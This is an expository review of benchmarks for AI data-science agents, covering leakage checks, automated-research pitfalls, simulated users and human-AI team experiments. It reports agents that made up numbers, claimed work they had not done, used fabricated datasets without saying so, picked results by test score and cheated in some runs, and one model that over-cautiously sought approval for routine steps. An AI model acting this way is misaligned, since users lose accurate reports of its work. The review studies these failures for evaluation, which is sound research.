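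They tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from BLADE. Five conclusions passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, about class sizes in California schools, passed on its average answer of 55.8 but failed on its overlap of 0.28. A question about mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks with an overlap of 0.10. At least one run on every dataset produced a yes, so a user who ran the agent once could have been misled about any of the six conclusions that failed a check.

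An agent that fails both checks can still be right. In all five cases, the agent's average answer was no, which may be correct. The method is designed to catch a yes that lacks support, and it is little help in judging an unsupported no.

Some failures may also be false alarms. Swapping the column names tended to change the agent's conclusions the most, but it would confuse many human analysts too, since only the column descriptions would show that the names were wrong. People also disagree about unaltered data. Of 29 human analyses of BLADE's red-card question, 76% concluded that the answer was yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs.

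The bigger limitation is that these checks don't catch a consistent mistake. If the supermarket asked whether its records can predict who will leave, a model that used the cancellation calls would make the answer a strong yes every time on the real data and a no on the shuffled data. The leaky model would therefore pass both checks.

Researchers can also add a relationship of known size instead of removing one. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) did this with a well-known dataset on job training, to check whether an agent was reciting the published effect of $1,794. The agent's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of change in the true effect, so it was using the data. Its estimates were still inaccurate, and even the paper's own specialised agent had a median error of 52% on the harder version of the task.

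### Four pitfalls in automated research

Agents that run a whole research project make choices that a check of the final model would miss. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it before.

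**Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets without being told how hard they were. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest fifth of the datasets 18% of the time, and 47% of the time when it could see the best previous score on each dataset.

**Leaking test data.** The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that had not seen those labels could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system peeked at the test data. Agent Laboratory reported 71% in one run where the limit was 70%, because it had used only part of the dataset. On a sample of 500 records, for example, a model with an expected accuracy of 70% would score at least 71% by chance nearly a third of the time. Both systems sometimes used partial or made-up datasets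 without mentioning it in their papers.

**Misusing metrics.** The systems had to choose between two equally valid measures that gave different results. Their choice could depend on which measure came first in the instructions, and they sometimes substituted one of their own, but they did not favour the one that made their results look better.

**Selecting results afterwards.** The researchers took five versions of a project and reversed their test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Both systems still tended to select versions with high test scores. Selecting this way inflates results even if every version is sound. If 20 models are all truly 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 74% on average on 400 test records.

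These systems used older models, and newer models may behave differently. The selection problem is less likely to disappear with better models, because it comes from software that shows the test scores to whatever chooses the winner. Developers could fix it by withholding those scores until the system has made its choice.

### What the checks cost and how often they are wrong

LeakBench's check takes little compute. On the artificial records, a program can delete the flagged columns and refit the model without a language model, and an agent that does the repair itself needs about 400 tokens of feedback. Labelling the columns takes the most effort, because it requires somebody who knows when each value is recorded.

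The check made no mistakes on 90 constructed cases, including some with misleading column names. However, the researchers wrote the labels themselves, and independent clinicians have not reviewed them. The program also accepts whatever an agent declares about a variable's sources without verifying it, so a false declaration could go undetected.

The shuffling checks take much more computation, at 200 runs per question. Most of the 11 verdicts settled within five runs, so a user could start with a few and continue only if the answer is unclear. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) ran each data-science prompt 100 times but acknowledges that practical users may need fewer runs. Asking an agent how reliable its answer is would take less computation, but Rewolinski and colleagues found that these estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual results on real data, and 0.18 on shuffled data.

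A language model can also audit the work for mistakes that nobody has written a program to detect. In the study of the four pitfalls, an LLM auditor was right 51% of the time when it read only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it would raise many false alarms if most analyses were sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 analyses are faulty and the auditor judges 74% of each kind correctly. It would catch 74 faulty analyses and wrongly flag 234 sound ones, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

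Auditors may do better when the misconduct is obvious. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families detected the cheating in five runs where the researchers already knew about it. They also read the logs of 40 runs and flagged none of them. Five obvious cases are too few to show how often such auditors would miss a subtle leak.

An audit also has to distinguish mistakes in the logs from mistakes in the report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when an analysis is not justified. Experts read 32 reports from runs in which the agent had gone ahead anyway. In 17 of them, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a ruled-out action, but in the other 15 it left out the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute. Counting every bad step in the logs as a failure would therefore penalise agents that correct themselves. The LLM judges agreed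 only moderately with the experts.

High failure rates are hard to interpret without knowing the audit's false-alarm rate. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports overclaiming in 78% of 800 research runs and circular validation in 69%. These rates could reflect frequent agent errors, strict auditing or both.

### Adding the checks to existing benchmarks

MLE-bench protects its scores from some of these mistakes because the agent never sees the test answers. An agent that copies validation records into its training data will overestimate its own accuracy, but this won't raise its final score. The benchmark could also record the score each agent predicts for itself and report how far it is from the actual score. This would take almost no extra work, and a large average gap would show that agents' accuracy claims are unreliable in work without a hidden test set.

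Hiding the answers does not help when the data that everyone receives contains the leak, as with the username that reveals who got a free pizza. For those competitions, the organisers would have to label the columns, as LeakBench does. They would also need each agent's code, not just its predictions, so that they could refit the model without the invalid columns.

InsightBench would suit the shuffling check, since its original score does not penalise false insights. Running the agent once more on a shuffled copy of each table would show how many relationships it reports when there are none. The scorer would have to ignore claims about single columns, because shuffling does not change the counts within a column, such as how many incidents involve printers.

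Benchmarks that save logs, such as DSAEval, could add an audit for leakage, but averaging the audit mark with the others would hide serious faults. Under DSAEval's weights, a leaky analysis marked 2 for reasoning, 9 for code and 10 for its result would still get 7.3 out of 10. A stricter design withholds the score until the work passes the audit. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of AI-written papers that assesses the science only after an integrity audit. The audit found defects in 114 of 135 papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

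With a rule like this, one false alarm cancels an otherwise good result. The rule is reasonable for a check such as LeakBench's, where anyone can look up when a hospital recorded a value. It should not apply to an LLM auditor that is wrong a quarter of the time. That auditor's findings would be more useful as a separate figure, with experts reviewing a sample of them.

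## Simulated users and how well they stand in for people

An agent could avoid relying on the cancellation calls if it asked the supermarket's marketing director when it would have to make its predictions. In most benchmarks, it has nobody to ask. Hiring people to answer agents' questions is slow and expensive, and two people may answer the same question differently. Some benchmarks, such as PrepBench, therefore use a simulated user, which is a language model given instructions about what the client wants. The agent can't see these instructions and has to find out the details through conversation.

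### How IDA-Bench turns a notebook into a user

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *IDA-Bench*, built their simulated users from the decisions of real analysts. They did this in five steps:

1. They collected 15,108 Python notebooks that people had uploaded to Kaggle in the 90 days before May 2025, because models were less likely to have seen recent ones in training. Automatic filters and a manual review reduced these to 25.
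2. A language model removed code that did not contribute to the final predictions, such as intermediate charts. The researchers ran the shortened notebook, and its score on held-out records became the human baseline.
3. A language model turned the notebook's decisions into short written "insights". There are 209 in total, or six to ten per task.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the analyst. It starts with general requests and reveals an insight when the agent asks for guidance or does something that contradicts one.
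5. The agent writes and runs code, then submits predictions. It succeeds if they are at least as accurate as the notebook's.

In one task, the agent predicts which passengers on a damaged spaceship ended up in another dimension. Some passengers have no recorded spending, and one of the insights is that a blank means they spent nothing. If the agent proposes filling the blanks with average spending, the simulated user should correct it, but an agent that never mentions the blanks may never learn what they mean.

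The table shows the results for all six models. A result counts as close if the agent matched or beat the notebook, or fell short by less than 5% of the notebook's distance from a perfect score. If the notebook was 80% accurate, for example, any accuracy above 79% would be close.

| Model | Valid submission (%) | Matched or beat the notebook (%) | Close (%) | Average turns with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
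| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 40 | 64 | 18.2 |
| o4-mini | 96 | 40 | 68 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 40 | 56 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 24 | 56 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 12 | 32 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 9.7 |

A score of 40% is 10 successes in 25 tasks, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a success rate p in n tasks, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

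For p = 0.4 and n = 25, this is (0.477 ± 0.207) ÷ 1.154, or about 23% to 59%. DeepSeek-V3's 24% falls inside that range, so the test can't reliably separate it from the three leaders. Many failures were also narrow. o4-mini came close in 68% of tasks, so in 28% of all tasks it got no credit because of a small difference in accuracy.

All six models are well over a year old, and their successors would probably score much higher. The results are now more useful for understanding the test than for measuring what agents can do.

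### Over-confident and over-cautious agents

Three models tied for first place but conversed in very different ways. Li and colleagues describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet as over-confident because it often proceeded before the simulated user had revealed the relevant insights. In one task, the user recommended compressing two sets of text features separately before combining them, but Claude dismissed the suggestion and submitted results from an earlier model.

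Gemini 2.5 Pro was over-cautious. It repeatedly restated its plan and asked for approval, sometimes stretching routine data cleaning to the limit of 30 rounds, and it failed some tasks because it ran out of turns. This was partly due to the agents' instructions, which told them to get an explicit "yes" before any consequential change to the data. The same model might have been less cautious with different instructions.

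In the supermarket project, an over-confident agent might predict which customers will go ninety days without a purchase before the director says he cares about sixty. An over-cautious agent might ask him to approve the removal of each duplicate card. The director would probably soon find the over-cautious agent useless, but IDA-Bench scores only the final predictions, so the extra questions don't lower the agent's score unless the conversation reaches the limit. PrepBench does lower an agent's score for unnecessary questions.

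Scoring only the predictions also misses false reports to the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported optimising a model's settings when it had simply chosen them. A director who believed that report would have no reason to ask for more work on the settings. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes summarised work they had not done and made up the numbers. o3 ran about one piece of code per task on average, which helps explain why it so rarely submitted anything valid.

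### Other simulated users

Tapilot-Crossing is older than IDA-Bench. Li and colleagues report that language models in an imaginary company produced its 1,024 interactions from five Kaggle tables, and that people then filtered them. Tapilot-Crossing focuses on users who make vague requests, while IDA-Bench focuses on users with opinions about how to do the analysis.

*Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger benchmark, ConDABench, with 1,420 problems drawn from 338 articles and notebooks that analyse public data. A language model extracts each question and its answer from an article, but articles rarely state every choice behind a result. One problem is to find how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets. The answer is a correlation of −0.1259, but the question does not define "low-budget".

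To recover the definition, a second model writes code for the question without seeing the answer. A third model compares the code's result with the answer and gives hints until they match. In this example, they match when the threshold for low-budget is $1,000,000. The researchers discarded about 41% of the extracted questions because they never reached a match. During the test, the simulated user can see the code but not the answer. If the agent asks what counts as low-budget, the simulated user gives the threshold. If the agent gives a final answer based on a different threshold, the conversation ends without the simulated user objecting.

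*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that make charts. Fifty of its 260 tasks involve a simulated user, and each of these contains about three deliberate ambiguities. The most common kind is a request for the "top" items that does not specify how many. The simulated user has a description of what it really wants and rules for how to react. A rule might be to answer "the last three quarters" if the agent asks what "recent" means, or to complain if the agent plots the wrong period. A separate filter refuses requests for code, column names or the answer itself. Simulating the user costs one to five cents per task.

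These three benchmarks each give the agent one kind of user. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) varies the user. It takes 200 scientific tasks from five existing benchmarks, including DiscoveryBench, and has agents do each one with five simulated researchers. Four of the researchers have a profile of roughly 200 attributes, such as occupation, language and communication style. One is a business manager who prefers brief messages, and another is an agronomist who likes detailed guidance and familiar methods. The fifth has no profile. The task and its grading stay the same, and only the simulated researcher sees the profile.

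### Scoring the conversation and scoring the outcome

| Benchmark | What the simulated user knows | Score for the conversation | Score for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA-Bench | Insights from a notebook | None | Whether the predictions match or beat the notebook's |
| ConDABench | Code that produces the reference answer | A separate mark based on six criteria | Whether the answer matches |
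| DV-World (interactive tasks) | The real request and rules for reacting | Part of the rubric, and a rate that multiplies the total | Accuracy and appearance of the chart |
| PersonaScienceBench | Background to the task, and usually a personal profile | Missing facts recovered and repeated wording, reported separately | The original benchmark's grade |

ConDABench gives conversation a separate mark, but there is reason to doubt that this mark rewards good conversations. An LLM judge rates three good habits (asking for clarification, explaining the steps and offering an insight) and three bad ones (repetition, ignoring instructions and unnecessary work). A statistical model then combines the six ratings into a single verdict. Dutta and colleagues trained this model on 80 conversations that people had labelled good or bad. The table shows results for four combinations of model and harness.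 The Assistants API is OpenAI's own harness for running code, and "tool calling" is a simpler one.

| Model and harness | Correct (%) | Good conversation (%) | Asked for clarification (%) | Explained its steps (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, tool calling | 81.1 | 92.5 | 3.3 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| o4-mini, tool calling | 72.5 | 92.9 | 3.3 | 16.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Assistants API | 71.7 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 98.1 | 2.5 |
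| Gemini 1.5 Pro, tool calling | 47.7 | 40.8 | 69.3 | 24.0 | 3.1 |

GPT-4.1-mini asked for clarification and explained its steps far more often than o3, yet the statistical model classified far fewer of its conversations as good. The two agents offered insights almost equally often, and GPT-4.1-mini did unnecessary work only slightly more often. The statistical model therefore seems to give lower ratings to conversations with some of the habits that the criteria describe as good. It may have learned from its 80 examples that long conversations tend to go badly, which would also help explain why agents that hardly conversed got high marks.

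The same table raises doubts about how much ConDABench tests interaction. o3 was right 81% of the time but asked for clarification in only 3% of conversations, so it solved at least 77% of the problems without asking. Most of the questions were apparently clear, or had hidden details that a good model could guess. On the 103 problems that took the most attempts to reconstruct from the article, o3's score fell to 54%. Those problems are probably a better test of whether an agent needs to ask. Dutta and colleagues conclude that newer models solve more problems but are not necessarily better at long conversations. The results fit this conclusion, but a short conversation is not a weakness if the request was clear.

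DV-World makes the conversation harder to ignore. Its final score is

final score = rubric score × interaction success rate

The rubric covers the conversation as well as the chart. Grok-4 came first with 40.4% and GPT-5.2 came third with 35.1%. Their rubric scores were almost the same, at 51.1% and 50.6%, but their interaction success rates were 79.6% and 69.3%, so nearly all of the difference between them came from the conversation. People scored 79.6% on a sample of these tasks, with other participants marking their work.

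Meng and colleagues also compared agents with and without permission to ask questions. Asking raised Gemini 3 Pro's performance by 23% but lowered the performance of weaker models, whose badly chosen questions seem to have confused them. In about 60% of its errors, GPT-5.2 understood the request but failed to carry it out. A single combined score would not reveal this, and developers need to know it because they would fix these errors by improving the charting code rather than the questions.

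PersonaScienceBench keeps its measures apart. On tasks where the request leaves out necessary facts, it calculates

fact recovery = required facts the agent obtained ÷ required facts missing from the request

If the supermarket's director had left out the definition of leaving, the region and the deadline, an agent that learned two of them would have a fact recovery of 67%. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models, including these:

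| Model | Task score, no profile | Task score, average of four profiles | Fact recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.2 | 48.2 | 75.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 93.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.9 | 46.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 37.6 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.1 | 32.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.4 | 31.6 | 68.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash recovered more of the missing facts than Gemini 3.7 Flash but scored 16 points lower on the tasks, so finding out what the user wants is evidently a different skill from delivering it. GPT-6 Astra recovered every missing fact in 20% to 42% of its failed conversations, depending on the profile, and in none of those without a profile.

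However, each model played both the agent and the researcher. When GPT-5.5 loses six points with the profiles and GPT-5 mini gains five, the changes could come from how well each model works with different people or from how well it plays them. A model that gives away information easily as the researcher might also score higher on fact recovery without asking better questions as the agent. Using the same model as the researcher for all 23 agents would remove this ambiguity, though it might favour agents that behave like that model.

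### How much the choice of simulator matters

If a simulated user is a good substitute for a person, replacing one competent simulator with another should hardly change the scores. Dutta and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open model, as the user, the judge or both, while they kept GPT-4o as the agent under test.

| Simulated user | Judge: GPT-4o (%) | Judge: Qwen3-32B (%) |
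|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.1 | 68.7 |

Changing the user raised the score by 4.1 or 2.3 points, depending on the judge. Changing the judge raised it by 7.4 or 5.6 points, depending on the user. The judge mattered more here, but a few points from the user would be enough to reorder models with similar scores.

The effect is larger for customer-service agents, which handle things like orders and refunds. *Lost in Simulation* found that their success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The errors also differed between populations of real users, so a correction that made the simulated scores right on average could still leave them wrong for some groups.

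In IDA-Bench, changing how much the simulated user reveals may matter more than changing the model. Li and colleagues replaced their vague analyst with one that works through a precise list of steps, up to three at a time. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 24% to 40%, although it took nearly twice as long. (The paper's text gives 38%. The two figures fit eight successes in 20 and 21 tasks respectively.) The researchers conclude that the main failures come from the agents rather than from the behaviour of one simulated user, and the agent did still fail most tasks with clearer guidance. But the original score represents six successes in 25 tasks, so the experiment is too small to show how much the choice of user matters.

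DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 25% of tasks in a single attempt, but on only 5% in all three attempts. Some of this inconsistency may come from the simulated user, whose replies also vary between attempts. Researchers could measure how much of the variation comes from the agent and how much from the user by running each agent several times with several simulated users.

### Comparing simulators with people

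Two simulators could produce similar scores while both behaving unlike people, so stable scores are not evidence of realism. The largest comparison with people, a 2026 study also set in customer service, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators disclosed more information, pushed back less and rated the agents more favorably than people did.

All three differences could make agents look better than they are. Suppose the supermarket's director asks why customers are leaving, and the agent asks which region he is interested in. A simulator might answer, "The north, and by leaving I mean ninety days without a purchase." A real director might say only "the north", and the agent would still need to realise that "leaving" was ambiguous. If the agent then presented a doubtful result, the simulator would be more likely than the director to accept it and rate it highly.

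These results may not fully apply to data science. Customers usually know whether they want a refund, whereas an analyst may change the question after seeing the data. An analyst is also more likely to notice a technical mistake, so a simulator that rarely objects could be even less realistic as an analyst.

DV-World comes closest to such a check for data work. Meng and colleagues audited 150 conversations and found that GPT-5-mini, their usual simulated user, was faithful to the hidden request in 88.67% of them. In the other 17, the agent may have received misleading information. The simulator's results correlated with human ratings at 0.86.

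The correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper reports a p-value below 0.04, but a correlation that strong across 150 conversations would have a p-value many orders of magnitude smaller. A value near 0.04 would fit about six data points, so the correlation may have been calculated from a few averages. The audit also found that faithfulness fell to 84% without the reaction rules and to 85.33% without the filter, but these are differences of seven and five conversations out of 150, which could easily be chance.

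More importantly, a simulated user can be faithful to its hidden request without behaving like a person. It could report the request perfectly every time because it never forgets, misspeaks or changes its mind. The audit can detect a simulator that invents a requirement or leaks information it should have withheld, but not one that is too clear, too patient or too easily satisfied, because such a simulator can still answer faithfully.

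DV-World's choice of simulator may make this problem worse. DV-World tested nine models as the user and sorted them into three types. "Ideal mentors", such as GPT-5-mini, gave clear feedback and raised agents' scores by more than 21%. "Standard users" were less helpful, and "hard clients", such as GPT-4.1, were less clear and led agents to ask more ineffective questions. The benchmark uses GPT-5-mini because it is stable, cheap and suited to finding the most an agent can achieve. That goal is sensible, but the resulting score is closer to an agent's performance with an excellent client than with an average one. Reporting a second score with a hard client would show how much the agent depends on good explanations.

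Profiles do not solve the problem of realism either. They do change behaviour. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 1,100 more tokens per conversation for the agronomist who likes detail than for the researcher with no profile. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a profile does not show that the simulator faithfully represents a real researcher. Each profile also combines many traits, including a different language, so differences in results between profiles can't be traced to any single trait.

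One of the paper's example conversations shows how little a profile can limit the knowledge a model uses when it plays a person. The simulated researcher had an additional profile, with a background in education and curriculum design. When the agent could not run the approved analysis of gene activity because the statistical language R was missing, the researcher told it to fit a separate linear regression for each gene in Python, and to label the tests so that nobody would mistake them for the original method. The advice was good, but few curriculum designers know enough statistics to have given it.

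A better test of realism would give human analysts and simulators the same data tasks and the same agents, then compare what they disclose, when they object and how the agents rank with each group. The ranking matters most for a benchmark. It would still be right if simulators raised every agent's score by ten points, but not if they raised only the scores of agents that ask vague questions, which people would answer less generously. Experiments on how well people and agents work together could also use the same conversations.

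### Judging an analysis that nobody foresaw

A simulated analyst has to judge methods, but its script contains only the methods its writer anticipated. A simulated customer can usually judge the outcome instead, for example by checking whether a refund arrived.

Suppose the script for the supermarket project defines a lost customer as one who hasn't bought anything for ninety days. The agent notices the dip in March and asks whether to exclude that month. The real data scientist would look at the regions, remember the fault at the tills, and either agree or suggest repairing the records. If the fault isn't in the script, the simulated user has three options, and each causes a different problem.

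DV-World's instructions tell the simulated user to reply with a brief confirmation, such as "Sounds good", when the agent seems to be on track and has not asked a question, and the script has nothing relevant. This keeps the conversation moving, but an agent can get approval for a bad decision just by announcing it confidently. The agent might also take the approval as evidence that it was right and never check.

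A simulated user can steer the agent back to the approach in the original notebook. Li and colleagues tested a "gatekeeper", a second model that compares the simulated user's messages with detailed instructions from the notebook and corrects any contradictions. In conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the messages it flagged included suggestions to use a different type of model (five cases), a different way to convert categories into numbers (three) and a different set of variables (three). In one case, the simulated user proposed adding LightGBM, a popular prediction method, to a combination of two others. The gatekeeper rejected the idea because the notebook had not used LightGBM.

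This makes the test more consistent, but an analyst might well have followed the suggestion to try LightGBM and kept it if it improved the predictions. The gatekeeper treats the notebook's choices as the only correct ones, so the substitution problem now applies to the user as well as the agent. IDA-Bench's final score avoids this problem because better predictions earn full credit whatever the method.

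The third option is to improvise, as the simulated researcher did when R was missing. This produces the most natural conversation, but the quality of the advice depends on the model playing the user, and there is no reference to check it against. If the same model also plays the agent, the user and agent may agree on a shared misconception. An agent that followed bad advice and failed would also lose marks for the user's mistake.

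The simulated user's script is sometimes wrong. In one ConDABench problem, the question is which country had the highest death rate from indoor air pollution in 1990. The stored answer is Afghanistan, but the data show a higher rate for the Solomon Islands. To reach the stored answer, the model that reconstructed the analysis wrote code that deleted the Solomon Islands, and the simulated user relies on this code. If an agent asked whether to leave out any countries, the simulated user might tell it to leave out the Solomon Islands. A human analyst would probably have questioned the deletion. Dutta and colleagues had experts check 275 problems and found that about 7% needed correction.

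Scripts also leave out how analysts learn from the data. Li and colleagues give the example of an expert who decides which values are outliers only after seeing their distribution. In IDA-Bench, the notebook's author has already made that decision, and the simulated user has it from the first message. It is also instructed not to ask for charts, which are one of the main ways people notice something unexpected. ConDABench leaves out open-ended requests, such as "Give me some insights about this data," and users who change their minds.

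Benchmark designers could reduce these problems without replacing the simulated user. The script could include facts that the user recalls only when the agent presents the right evidence. For example, the user might remember the till fault only after seeing a chart of March figures by region. This would reward agents for showing their findings, not just for asking questions. The simulator could also flag every reply not supported by its script. Experts could then review those replies, and the benchmark could report the agent's score with and without the affected tasks. If most conversations had at least one flagged reply, the simulator would be making too many of the user's decisions for the score to mean much.

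## Evaluating people and agents working together

A simulated user can help show whether an agent asks good questions, but not whether a real data scientist does better work with the agent than without it. Testing that requires an experiment with people, and its value depends on what the researchers compare the data scientist and agent with.

### Three arms and the gain over the best alone

The basic design has three arms, which are conditions for attempting the same tasks: a person alone, the agent alone, and both together. The main result is

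gain over the best alone = score together − the higher of the two separate scores

Suppose the supermarket's data scientists get 60% of their analyses right alone and 75% right with an agent. If the agent gets 85% right alone, the gain is 75 − 85, or −10 points. A study that didn't test the agent alone would show a 15-point improvement, but not that people were making the agent's results worse.

Most studies don't test the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI across many kinds of tasks. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better separately,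 the people or the AI. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when most of the studies used older, non-generative AI.

Part of that loss may come from the way researchers calculate it. If a person and an agent are equally good, chance will still put one of them ahead in an experiment, and researchers then compare the team with whichever scored higher. With 30 people or runs in each group, this would make an equally good team look about 0.10 standard deviations worse. That is too little to explain all of a 0.35 loss, though the bias is larger in smaller experiments. Researchers can avoid it by using half of the tasks to decide whether the person or the agent is better alone, and the other half to measure the team's gain or loss.

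Results also varied widely around the average. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but these studies may also have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the meta-analysis. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong.

### What a reviewer adds

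Working together often means that the agent produces an analysis and a person checks it. The team's accuracy is then

team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

where a is the agent's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the person fixes, and o is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. If a = 0.8, c = 0.5 and o = 0.05, the team's accuracy is 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86. If the person fixes only 20% of the errors and spoils 10% of the right answers, it is 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76, which is lower than the agent's accuracy alone.

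The person improves on the agent only if

c ÷ o > a ÷ (1 − a)

For an agent that is right 80% of the time, c has to be more than four times o, and for one that is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times o. The first reviewer, who raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, would lower the better agent's accuracy from 95% to about 93% with the same c and o.

For a positive gain, the team must be more accurate than the data scientist working alone, as well as more accurate than the agent. If she would have been right 90% of the time alone, a team accuracy of 86% is a loss of four percentage points, although working with the agent may have saved her several hours.

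One way to reduce the damage is to have people check only doubtful answers. Suppose the agent gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 30 as uncertain, including 15 of the wrong ones. If the first reviewer checks all 100 answers, she fixes 10 and spoils 4, leaving 86 right. If she checks only the 30 flagged answers, she fixes 7.5 and spoils 0.75 on average, leaving nearly 87 right with less than a third of the checking. The second total assumes that she is equally good at fixing flagged and unflagged errors, but flagged questions may be harder.

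*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people alone and AI alone did about equally well on a set of low-confidence questions. Three different ways of combining them all did better, with odds of a right answer 2.6 to 2.8 times as high. For example, if each were right 40% of the time alone, odds 2.7 times as high would mean they were right about 64% of the time together. These were not data-science tasks, and the result covers only questions chosen for low confidence, where there was more room to improve.

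### Human time and autonomy

An accuracy score doesn't measure how much time the person spent. Testini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should count human labour as well as the quality of the result, and should measure how reliability changes as the agent gets more autonomy. Among the benchmarks in their survey, they credit only IDA-Bench with progress towards this.

To measure this, evaluators would run the same agent on the same tasks with different amounts of supervision, then plot the share of right answers against the level of autonomy. Invented figures for the supermarket show how a company could use the results. The last two columns add the data scientist's time to the expected cost of errors, which is the share of wrong analyses multiplied by the cost of each one.

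| Data scientist's role | Her time (hours) | Right (%) | Total if an error costs 10 hours | Total if an error costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets each step | 4 | 90 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Approves each step | 1.5 | 88 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Reviews only the end | 0.5 | 86 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| Absent | 0 | 80 | 2.0 | 20.0 |

The best level of autonomy depends on the task. She should review only at the end for a routine chart, where an error wastes ten hours, but approving each step is slightly better for a decision about opening hours, where an error might waste a hundred.

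Reliability may rise with autonomy if the person often changes the agent's correct answers to wrong ones. The curve relating the two describes only the agent and group of people tested, so evaluators would have to measure it again after a major model release.

### AgentDS

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared agents alone with people using AI. Its benchmark has 17 prediction challenges in six industries: commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. The challenges include predicting which customers will redeem a coupon and predicting which patients are ready to leave hospital.

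The researchers generated all of the data. Each challenge has a main table and extra files, such as images, PDFs or customer reviews. The researchers put some of the information that determines the outcome into the extra files, and checked that standard methods using only the table did poorly. In an earlier insurance dataset built the same way, the crucial information was in pictures of roofs.

They then held a ten-day competition in October 2025. It attracted more than 400 registrations, and 29 teams with a total of 80 people made successful submissions. Teams could have up to four members, use any AI tools and submit up to 100 times per challenge. Each challenge had its own measure of accuracy, which the researchers converted to a score based on rank:

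score = (n − rank) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of teams that submitted to the challenge. If 21 teams submitted, the team in sixth place would score 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A team that skipped a challenge scored 0. The researchers averaged the scores within each industry and then averaged the six industry averages.

This ranking also included AI systems that worked without human help. Three were agents that could write code, run it and improve it for up to ten minutes per challenge. Five were language models that had to write a complete program in reply to a single prompt, with their reasoning turned off or set low where possible.

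| Entry | How it worked | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | People with any AI tools | 0.860 |
| MorphMind | Agent | 0.510 |
| Claude Code | Agent | 0.458 |
| GPT-5.5 | Single prompt | 0.415 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single prompt | 0.391 |
| Julius AI | Agent | 0.382 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Single prompt | 0.325 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Single prompt | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o | Single prompt | 0.183 |
| Median team | People with any AI tools | 0.156 |

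The best team scored far above every AI system, and all eight AI systems scored above the median team. The second result is mostly due to the scoring method. A team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the rest would score 1 ÷ 6, or 0.167, which is above the median. The AI systems attempted every challenge, so their scores can't be compared with those of teams that specialised.

A better comparison uses only the teams that submitted to each challenge. On average, MorphMind's predictions beat about half of those submissions, so it was roughly as good as a typical team that attempted the challenge. (The scoring has another oddity. According to the paper, the team in last place gets slightly more than 0, but the formula gives it exactly 0, the same as a team that skipped the challenge.)

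### Whether collaboration beat either alone

Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The competition provides no evidence that the combination outperforms people alone, because every team was free to use AI. The best team may have been skilled enough to score 0.860 without it. Even if AI helped them, there is no way to tell from their score how much.

The comparison with AI alone is based on evidence, but the conditions were unequal. A team had ten days for the 17 challenges, while an agent had less than three hours in total. A team could also submit up to 100 times per challenge and see its score each time, which let it tune its model to the test data. The best team was the highest scorer of 29, while there were only three agents.

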